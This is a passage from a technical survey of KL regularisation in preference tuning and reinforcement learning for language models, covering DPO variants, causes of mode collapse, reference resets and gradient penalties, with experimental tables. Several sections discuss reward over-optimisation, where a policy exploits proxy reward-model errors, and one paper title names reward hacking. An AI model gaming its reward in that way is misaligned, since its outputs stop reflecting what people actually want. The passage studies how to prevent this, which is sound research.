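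Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds the KL penalty that DPO lacks. It keeps the DPO loss on the dataset and adds a multiple of the KL, estimated from fresh samples of the policy. These samples need no labels or reward model. The update multiplies the gradient of each sample's log-probability by its log-ratio. This gives the correct KL gradient for whole responses and is equivalent to using k1 in the reward.

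They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, training Pythia models for one pass through the data with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

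The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model moved at least 1.3 nats per token from its reference, about four times the rate in the runs that Ziegler and colleagues held near 8 nats. The explicit penalty reduced the KL and raised the win rate, which suggests that much of DPO's movement did not help. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results, and it gives up part of DPO's simplicity because the policy must generate text during training.

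Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the training offline and change the divergence. Their method, χPO, implicitly combines the KL with the chi-squared divergence. If ρ is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), a penalty of β times the KL plus half the chi-squared gives an optimal policy that satisfies

r = β(log ρ + ρ) + a constant.

χPO replaces log ρ with log ρ + ρ, a one-line change in the code. The two expressions are similar when ρ is small but diverge as it grows. To reach a 90% preference at β = 0.1 by raising only the chosen response's probability, ρ must reach 3.5 billion under DPO but only about 20 under χPO.

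The change also gives rare evidence more weight. The earlier policy gave the neglected third response 99% of the time. If the data contained one comparison in which that response lost to the first, it would add about 5.4 to the policy's DPO loss and about 500 to its χPO loss at β = 0.5. A few such comparisons would be enough to rule the policy out. If the third response never appears, the data provide no more evidence against the policy under χPO than under DPO.

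Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, and that the amount of data it needs depends only on the coverage of that policy, whereas the amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy it could represent. χPO therefore has a theoretical advantage, but coverage is measured by the chi-squared divergence plus 1, so the guarantee is useless at the KLs in the table, as with chi-squared penalties in RLHF.

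Another common repair adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which rewards the model for keeping the reference's responses likely. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't give the same guarantee for general model classes, but their proof concerns the worst case, so the term may still help in ordinary use. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on unrelated tasks in common-sense completion and mathematics. Performance declined significantly with DPO and IPO, but not with a method that adds a KL term estimated from existing data.

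### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can still get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' main experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

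SLiC uses the loss max(0, 1 − βΔ), which stops widening the gap Δ once it reaches 1/β but doesn't narrow it again. With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL and then fell. With small values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The KL kept growing afterwards while the summaries got worse.

The smallest model did worst, with higher KLs and lower win rates at the same settings. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, and with the largest model it showed little or none. Some of IPO's advantage at a given β may reflect its smaller target gap. But a difference in effective β alone can't explain its better curve for the largest model, since changing β only moves to another point on the same curve.

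The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to RLHF also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in the square root of the KL fits about as well, so the results support a win rate that rises and then falls as the KL grows, but they don't establish which formula it follows.

The most useful finding for choosing β is that, at a fixed model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the quality of the generated summaries. Every curve that DPO code normally prints can therefore improve while the output gets worse. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation, even though length is one of the easiest features for these methods to exploit.

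These are 2024 experiments on small models and short summaries, with some similar results for Gemma 2 on dialogue. The 2026 survey by Raheja and Pochhi still gives weak coverage as the reason PPO can outperform DPO on data that lacks diversity.

### Choosing the reference

The usual reference is the supervised fine-tuned model that generated the responses people compared. It gives these responses reasonable probabilities, so the log-ratios are computed on text that the policy might generate. Training also starts from this model, so every log-ratio is initially zero.

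The responses in public preference datasets often come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their model on the chosen responses and use the result as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. They did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for the Anthropic dialogue data, whose responses came from an unknown language model. Without this step, the reference might assign very low probability to both responses, and DPO could reduce the loss by changing the relative odds of two texts that the policy would almost never produce.

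The reference contributes one fixed number for each pair, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x). Since the dataset doesn't change, the code can calculate these numbers once and then unload the reference model. Ranking accuracy can mislead because the implicit reward subtracts this number from the policy's own log-ratio. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 10 nats more likely than the chosen one. At β = 0.5, the policy fits a 90% preference by shifting that difference 4.4 nats toward the chosen response. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still makes the rejected response 5.6 nats, or about 270 times, more likely.

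DPO can also train a weaker model with a stronger one as the reference. In theory, the optimum is then a tilted version of the stronger model. But the stronger model enters the loss only through the relative probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair, and these are a poor guide to the answers it would generate itself. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan, 2024) found that a stronger reference could improve results, but only if it was similar to the model being trained, so the supervised model remains the sensible default.

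### SimPO and ORPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference altogether. As Raheja and Pochhi give it, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( (c/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (c/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a target margin. The original calls c "β", but it isn't a KL weight, because there is no reference to measure a KL from.

SimPO saves the memory and computation that the reference needs, and it trains the model's own log-probability, which is the quantity that matters in generation. Dividing by length stops a long answer from losing just because it has more tokens. For example, a chosen answer of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −80 averages −0.8 per token, and a rejected answer of 50 tokens at −35 averages −0.7. With c = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen answer's average must be 0.5 nats per token higher to meet the margin.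 It is currently 0.1 lower, so the gap must change by 0.6. If the whole change comes from the rejected answer, its total log-probability must fall by 30 nats.

Unlike DPO, SimPO keeps no record of how the original model behaved. If the original model gave one response a much higher probability for a good reason, such as grammar, DPO adds its correction to that difference, while SimPO requires the same margin for every pair. Only the learning rate and the length of training keep a SimPO model near its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi accept that SimPO outperforms DPO in published comparisons. This is plausible for the usual chat benchmarks, but it isn't evidence that the model keeps skills the preference data doesn't cover.

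Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also uses no reference model. Its loss adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response to a weighted term that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This merges two training stages into one. The supervised term works directly against likelihood displacement, since it penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. But it trains the model to imitate the dataset's chosen responses, even if they are mediocre or narrow, rather than to stay close to an earlier model.

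### A procedure for β

The DPO loss uses log-ratios summed over tokens, which is worth confirming in the code before training. If the code averages them over 200-token responses instead, the effective β is 200 times smaller, and a 90% preference at a nominal β of 0.1 requires a gap of about 4,400 nats between the two responses' summed log-ratios.

1. Use the model that generated the preference data as the reference, or fine-tune on the chosen responses first.
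2. Train at several values of β on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in their original DPO experiments.
3. Save checkpoints early, including several within the first quarter of the data.
4. For each checkpoint, generate new responses to held-out prompts. Estimate the KL from their average log-ratio, and have people or an independent judge compare them with the reference's responses.
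5. Test a few skills that the preference data don't cover.
6. Choose the checkpoint with the best judged quality. If two are about equal, take the one with the lower KL.

The fourth step gives up some of the convenience of an offline method, but we can't learn from the dataset what the policy does outside it. In the original sentiment experiment, where a classifier labelled pairs of generated film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward at each KL than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward. The loss didn't guarantee this result, and the summarisation results of Song and colleagues show how far DPO can drift from the reference.

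| What to inspect | β too small, or training too long | β too large |
|---|---|---|
| KL on new responses | High and still rising | Near zero |
| Judged quality | Peaks early, then falls | Hardly better than the reference |
| Chosen log-probabilities | Far below the reference's | Close to the reference's |
| Length and style | Exaggerated versions of what judges liked | Almost unchanged |
| Unrelated skills | Declining | Intact |

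If the KL keeps growing even at a large β, the data probably contain many comparisons that look unanimous, and IPO or a shorter run is a better remedy than raising β further. If the KL is modest but the new responses are strange, the more likely cause is poor coverage in the preference data. New comparisons between the policy's own responses can supply the missing data, and an explicit KL term like HyPO's can limit the drift without new labels.

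## Why a small β reduces variety

Reinforcement learning with a checker often makes a language model better at solving problems on the first attempt, but no better, or even worse, at solving them within many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found this decline both with the standard KL penalty and with none. After either kind of training, the models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

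Training can raise the average success rate with one attempt and lower it with many if it makes easy problems easier and hard ones impossible. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average success rate is 35% with one attempt and almost 100% with 50. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, the average is 50% however many attempts the model gets.

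### The mode-seeking explanation

Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the reverse KL, which textbooks describe as mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument.

The textbook example fits a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks, here an even mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3 and variance 1. A Gaussian that covers only one peak has a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats from the target, while a wide one with mean 0 and variance 10 has about 0.94, so minimising the reverse KL selects a single peak. The forward KLs are about 8.3 and 0.46 nats respectively, so minimising the forward KL selects the wide Gaussian, which covers both peaks but also puts a lot of probability in the gap between them.

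GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that this depends on the fitted distribution being too simple. A model that can represent both peaks can match the target exactly, which makes either KL zero. In KL-regularised training the target is the tilted reference, so a sufficiently flexible policy will be as varied as the tilted reference. They argue that with common settings this target itself has little variety.

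### A concentrated optimum

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, tilting makes the higher-scoring one e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, it exceeds 10⁴³. An entropy bonus with the same small weight has the same effect. A reward model can easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart, so at a small β, noise in its scores can make the tuned model almost never produce one of them.

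When answers have equal rewards, any imbalance between their probabilities in the reference model remains at every positive β. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure of variety, because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Many reference models don't meet that standard even before any training.

When the rarer answer also scores higher, β decides which of the two dominates. In one of their simulations, two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference made the first e^1.9 ≈ 6.7 times as likely as the second. Tilting makes them equally likely when

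β = (1 − 0.75)/1.9 ≈ 0.13,

and the trained policy did switch from the first to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By the same formula, neither peak is more than three times as likely as the other only for β between about 0.08 and 0.31. A β chosen to balance one pair of answers will generally unbalance another.

Replacing the penalty with a forward KL from the reference doesn't solve this. Its optimum also keeps the reference's proportions when rewards are equal, but it is less extreme when they differ. In the earlier three-outcome example at β = 0.1, the unrewarded outcomes were about a thousand times more likely under this optimum than under the tilted reference. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the direction of the penalty doesn't guarantee variety, but the direction can still make a large difference.

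Their conclusion does not conflict with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference does. That probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, so the policy can still be very unbalanced.

A concentrated optimum also can't explain why a trained model's success rate over many attempts falls below the reference model's. With pass-or-fail rewards, tilting raises the pass rate on every prompt that the reference sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In the opening example, β = 0.5 would raise the two success rates from 60% and 10% to about 92% and 45%, so the model would solve more problems at any number of attempts. A trained model that does worse than its reference on the training problems has not reached the optimum.

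### What a limited model does

Dymetman studied this gap in a setup small enough to calculate everything exactly. Each sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model generates each token based on all the earlier ones, and its sequences pass about 35% of the time. The policy being trained is a bigram model, which generates each token based only on the previous one, so the last token can't depend directly on the first.

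| 1/β | β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The reference conditioned on passing, which is the limit of the tilted reference as β goes to zero, has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At small β, the trained policy was much further from this distribution than a bigram model has to be. Its total variation distance from the distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of outcomes) was about 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the best bigram model Dymetman found. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated references.

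A small β reduces variety partly because a limited model can often produce one correct answer reliably but not a varied set of them. To repeat one answer, the model only has to learn the next token at each step, whereas reproducing the reference's correct answers in the right proportions requires it to estimate at each step how likely every continuation is to pass the correctness check. Dymetman cites proofs that for some language models and simple checkers, no model of the same general kind can do this.

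As β shrinks, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. At β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of pass rate offsets one nat of KL, and at β = 0.001 it offsets ten. In one example, a policy passes 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right mix of correct answers, while a second policy passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KLs from the reference are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second has the higher penalised objective once β falls below about 0.064.

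The bigram model closest to the correct answers in forward KL passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the reference, because it can't cover all the correct sequences without also producing many wrong ones. For most uses, that coverage would not justify the errors.

But the limits of the bigram model explain only part of the collapse. To pass every time, the model must always follow a given middle token with the same last token, so each middle token can belong to only one passing sequence. That still allows three passing sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. A policy that produces these three in the reference's proportions passes as often as one that always produces 000, but it has a lower KL and therefore a higher penalised objective at every positive β. The bigram restriction accounts for the fall from nine sequences to three, but the fall from three to one must come from the way training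 proceeds.

Dymetman also found direct evidence for this. When he gave the policy the full memory of the reference, it could represent the ideal distribution, but exact gradient training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### How common answers pull ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could produce this. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, with one adjustable logit for each. When exact gradients raise the average reward, two outcomes i and j change relative to each other at the rate

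d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. An outcome that is already common gets a larger update even if its reward is no higher.

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Multiplying this advantage by each answer's probability gives 0.18 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the more common answer's lead grows. When the policy is correct 90% of the time, the ratio between the two correct answers has risen from 3:1 to about 8:1. At 99%, it is about 24:1, whereas the tilted reference would keep it at 3:1.

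Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the policy towards the reference's proportions. This pull is weak at small β, and weaker still for an answer the policy rarely gives. In real training, an answer that no longer appears in the samples gets no direct correction.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the training process can reduce variety. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original model's proportions, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. In other settings, it is useful to compare the mix of correct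 answers before and after training. If the mix has narrowed despite equal rewards, changing the optimum may not be enough to restore variety.

### Changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives a bonus to good answers that the reference rarely produces. It first picks an anchor z, the answer in the batch that is most likely under the reference among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every other answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

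R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

At the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference assigns to good answers, so they all become equally likely. If the reference makes a correct answer 100 times less likely than the anchor, that answer's bonus at β = 0.01 is only 0.046. MARA also affects how training proceeds, because the combined reward and penalty for a good answer falls as the policy gives that answer more often.

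In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still followed the required format. The results for open-ended chat were less clear. With the usual reverse KL penalty, MARA raised the estimated number of distinct responses among ten from 3.88 to 4.14, with standard errors of about 0.24. A measure of variety in meaning fell slightly. A version with a forward KL penalty raised the estimate to 4.62. Both versions scored better than the ordinary method on a reward model not used in training.

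On two molecule-design tasks, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the ordinary method at the main settings (6,834 versus 6,569 on one task), but overall structural variety was similar. When the researchers doubled the sigma setting, MARA found fewer molecules than the ordinary method in three of four comparisons.

Giving every good answer the same probability can also be undesirable. A checker that scores only the final answer would give a rambling solution and a clear one the same reward, and MARA removes the extra probability that the reference gives the clear one. Because far more rambling solutions are possible than clear ones, the exact optimum would put most of its probability on rambling. In practice, the policy starts from the reference and samples few such texts, which limits the damage.

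Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears in the current group of samples, which removes the advantage of being common. In the example with two correct answers, the rarer one's probability would grow faster until both reached 50%. In general, the method changes both how probabilities move during training and where they settle, with each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward.

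In a test on a grid whose four best regions had equal rewards, GRPO put most of its probability in one of them. The scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Making probabilities proportional to reward is sensible when wrong answers score zero, but less so when many answers are mediocre. If two outcomes scored 1 and another 1,000 scored 0.1, the best two would together get only about 2% of the probability. The method also requires a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. In mathematics, if the outcome is the final answer, all correct solutions to a problem count as one outcome, so the scaling does not help preserve different methods of solution.

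### Changing the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, samples several answers to each problem from the reference before training and stores them. It then separates the problems that the reference nearly always solves from the rest. The policy trains on the harder problems using the reward with no penalty, and on the easier ones using only a penalty based on the forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

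When the forward KL penalty is computed on stored correct answers, it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on them. The policy therefore keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing, whereas the usual reverse KL penalty acts only on answers the policy samples. The reference model also doesn't have to run during training.

Li, Zhou and colleagues report that DPH-RL has a higher success rate than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, with both one attempt and many, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because DPH-RL also removes the penalty from hard problems and trains on stored answers. These changes could account for much of the gain.

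*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the policy to match the reference conditioned on passing, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Every divergence in the family has the same ideal target, but the choice affects which approximation a limited model learns. Divergences closer to the forward KL preserve more variety but lose some accuracy, the same trade-off as in the bigram model.

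Distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), from Li, Li and colleagues, adds a second term to the GRPO loss. For each group of sampled answers, it calculates target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α sets how strongly the shares favour high rewards. It penalises the squared difference between these shares and the policy's own. The researchers present this as an approximation to the forward KL, and chose squared error because its gradients stay bounded.

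On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality against GRPO's 40.1%. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. DMPO's reported gains were 2.0% in mathematics and 2.3% on unrelated tasks. Better solutions suggest that the policy explored more, but these scores don't measure variety directly.

DMPO's balance is also weaker than the target formula suggests, because DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.05 nats per token, their shares differ by only about 5%, but one whole answer is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely as the other. The target also leaves out the reference, and the added term can't restore an answer that no longer appears in the samples.

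| Remedy | Effect on the optimum | Effect on how training approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Gives all good answers equal probability | Favours good answers that the policy gives less often |
| Inverse-probability scaling | Makes probability proportional to reward | Stops common outcomes from getting larger updates |
| DPH-RL | Replaces the penalty on easy problems and removes it on hard ones | Repeats the reference's stored correct answers |
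| Matching the reference's passing answers | Same as the usual limit when β goes to zero | Changes which approximation a limited model reaches |
| DMPO | Adds a pull towards reward-based shares | Balances answers within each sampled group |
| Lowering β in stages | None, for the same final β | Starts the last stage from a more varied policy |

The method in the last row is the simplest to try, since it needs no new loss. It is based on Dymetman's success in starting from a moderate β, which he tested only on the 27-sequence model. It can't help when the final optimum is too narrow, for instance because a reward model gives equally good answers different scores. The options then are to use a larger β or change the rewards.

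## Whether to freeze, move or drop the reference

The methods so far mostly keep the same reference throughout training. This is still the usual choice in RLHF, because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, which stays fixed as the policy moves. In a long run, however, the penalty on further movement can eventually cancel any further gain in reward. The options then are to move the reference towards the policy, lower β as training proceeds, or drop the penalty.

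| Choice | Typical use | Hold of the original model over a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference, fixed β | RLHF with a reward model; DPO | Constant |
| Periodic resets to the current policy | Long runs in which the reward has stalled | Weaker after each reset |
| Slowly averaged reference | Variants of DPO | Weakens continuously |
| Decaying β | Training with a checker, to slow the early loss of variety | Weakens on a schedule, sometimes to nothing |
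| No penalty | Training with a checker, especially for long reasoning or tool use | None |

### What a reset does

A reset copies the current policy into the reference. The measured KL returns to zero, and the policy keeps everything it has learned. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where this leads if each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round ends at the tilted reference, π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(u/β). The second round tilts π₁ in the same way:

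π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(u/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2u/β).

After k rounds, with k − 1 resets between them,

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(ku/β).

A single run with the original reference and a weight of β/k has the same optimum, so resets loosen the anchor by stages. In the example with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a reward of 1 for the first outcome only, three rounds at β = 1 give:

| Round | Equivalent β | Policy | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
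|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731, 0.161, 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.881, 0.072, 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.953, 0.028, 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.502 |

Training code normally logs the KL in the fourth column, which shrinks from round to round while the policy moves steadily away from the original model. Adding up the per-round values doesn't recover the true distance either, since they sum to only 0.209 nats. Anyone who resets the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original model and log the KL from that too.

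As the number of rounds k grows, β/k approaches zero and the policy concentrates on the top-scoring responses, whatever β is. The number of rounds therefore matters as much as β, and a β that suits a frozen reference is too small for a run with many resets. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, Ackermann and colleagues searched β values between 0.03 and 0.08 with a frozen reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets.

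A slowly averaged reference has the same effect without the jumps. After each step, the code replaces the reference's weights with 1 − α times their old values plus α times the policy's. The effect of averaging weights is hard to calculate, but averaging log-probabilities is a reasonable guide to it. If the policy stays at the optimum for its current reference, each update adds α/β to the factor that multiplies u in the exponent. After n updates, the equivalent KL weight relative to the original reference is β/(1 + αn). At α = 0.01, a hundred updates halve this weight, as one full reset would.

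### Resets compared with a smaller β

There would be little reason to use resets if they only lowered the effective β. Ackermann and colleagues compared the alternatives on summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. It labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models and judged the final summaries against reference summaries.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO with resets |
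|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. With the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β in the sweep matched resets. Ackermann and colleagues tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, so that each round had the same optimum as it would with resets. The schedule did better than any fixed β but not as well as resets.

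The proxy reward behaved roughly as the derivation predicts. With β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, a run has completed six rounds by step 1,200, which is equivalent to using a frozen reference with β = 0.05. Its proxy reward at that step was close to that of a run with a frozen reference and β = 0.06, but its gold reward was significantly higher. Since the two optima are nearly the same, the difference must come from how training approaches them.

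Ackermann and colleagues explain this result by the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, which is large where a small change to the policy's weights would change the average reward a lot. After each reset, the norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Each new round therefore started from a policy whose responses the reward model scored more accurately. The schedule lowers β but leaves the reference unchanged, so nothing keeps the policy in the region it has just reached.

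The link between a small gradient and an accurate reward is plausible. If two nearly identical responses get very different proxy rewards, and true quality varies smoothly, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is probably exploiting such an error. The formal argument assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, neither of which describes a language model. It also doesn't rule out a broad, flat region where the reward model is wrong.

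The resets may have helped partly by limiting an error in the penalty. The experiment used the TRL library's standard penalty, applied in the loss, which for GRPO means k3. In that position k3 can pull much too hard once the policy is far from its reference, and resets keep the policy close to its current reference. The derivation of β/k also assumes a reverse KL, so the schedule did not exactly match the resets. Repeating the comparison with k1 in the reward would show how much of the gain remains.

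The advantage also disappeared on a second task. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied the comparisons and judged the results. A fixed KL penalty and resets gave win rates of 16.9% and 17.4% respectively with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.6% and 27.1% with 1.5 billion, and 52.8% and 49.2% with 3 billion. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped early, which leaves time for only a few resets at the default of 200 steps per round. Longer rounds worked better on the summaries, because the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward has levelled off, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. Resets are worth trying in a long run that has stalled, but the evidence doesn't support them as a default.

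Ackermann and colleagues' preferred method drops the reference and penalises the squared gradient norm directly. It computes the gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to move towards flatter regions. On the instruction-following task this gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, better than the KL penalty at every size. The second gradient raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set of runs, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Penalising the gradient norm can therefore protect against an inaccurate reward without keeping the model close to its starting point, although few people have tried it.

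### Moving the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2025) applies this idea to DPO. Its method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), moves the reference during training, either by resets or by slow averaging.

DPO's loss depends only on the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so resetting the reference to the current policy makes every gap zero. The gradient's weight then returns to one half for every pair, including pairs the policy had already learned. At β = 0.5, fitting a 90% preference widens the gap by 4.4 nats each round. After three rounds, the gap measured from the original reference is 13.2 nats, which plain DPO would reach at β = 0.17.

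The final policy therefore no longer matches the preferences in the data at the nominal β. Its implicit reward, measured against the original reference, implies odds of 9³ = 729 to 1 for the chosen response, though people preferred it by only 9 to 1. Resets also add no constraint on responses outside the dataset, and the code has to recompute the reference's log-probabilities after each reset.

In the experiment on Reddit summaries, DPO with resets did slightly worse than DPO for both Pythia models and slightly better for both Qwen models, with no difference above 2 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO can't benefit in the same way because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. This is one group's test on one task, so it is weak evidence about other datasets. A moving reference may help a stalled DPO run, but a smaller β is simpler to try first.

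### A penalty that fades out

If the KL coefficient β decays to zero, nothing holds the model to the reference at the end of training, so any lasting benefit comes from the penalty's effect earlier in training. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RETOOLSQL* on a model that answers questions by writing database queries. The model can run a draft query and use the result to correct its mistakes before giving a final answer, and most of its reward depends on whether the final query returns the right data.

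The small E4B version of Google's Gemma 4 was trained once with no KL penalty and once with β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed from 0.40 to about 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, to 0.20, and the model kept improving after step 100. Its final accuracy with one answer per question was 2.09 percentage points higher than without a penalty, or 32 more correct answers out of 1,534. With a majority vote over 16 samples, the advantage was 1.96 points.

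The result fits Dymetman's finding that a moderate β early in training can prevent a later collapse. But the comparison doesn't include a run with β held at 0.005 or 0.001, so the gain may come from having some penalty early on, whether or not it decays. The gap of 32 questions could also be partly due to chance differences between runs.

The schedule can slow the loss of variety but can't add variety that the starting model lacks. Kakkar and colleagues' main model, with 31 billion parameters, started with much less entropy, at 0.17, which still fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 under the schedule. Training from the original instruction-tuned model raised single-answer accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7%, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, from 76.9% to 77.2%.

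### Training with a checker and no penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two widely used variants of GRPO from 2025, drop the KL penalty (β = 0) for reasoning tasks. One argument for this is that a program that compares the final answer with the correct one is harder to fool than a reward model. The penalty helps keep the policy close to outputs on which the reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary if the reward is accurate everywhere.

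Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics problems support this argument. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO, scoring responses with either a rule-based checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Source of the correctness score | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
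|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checker | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

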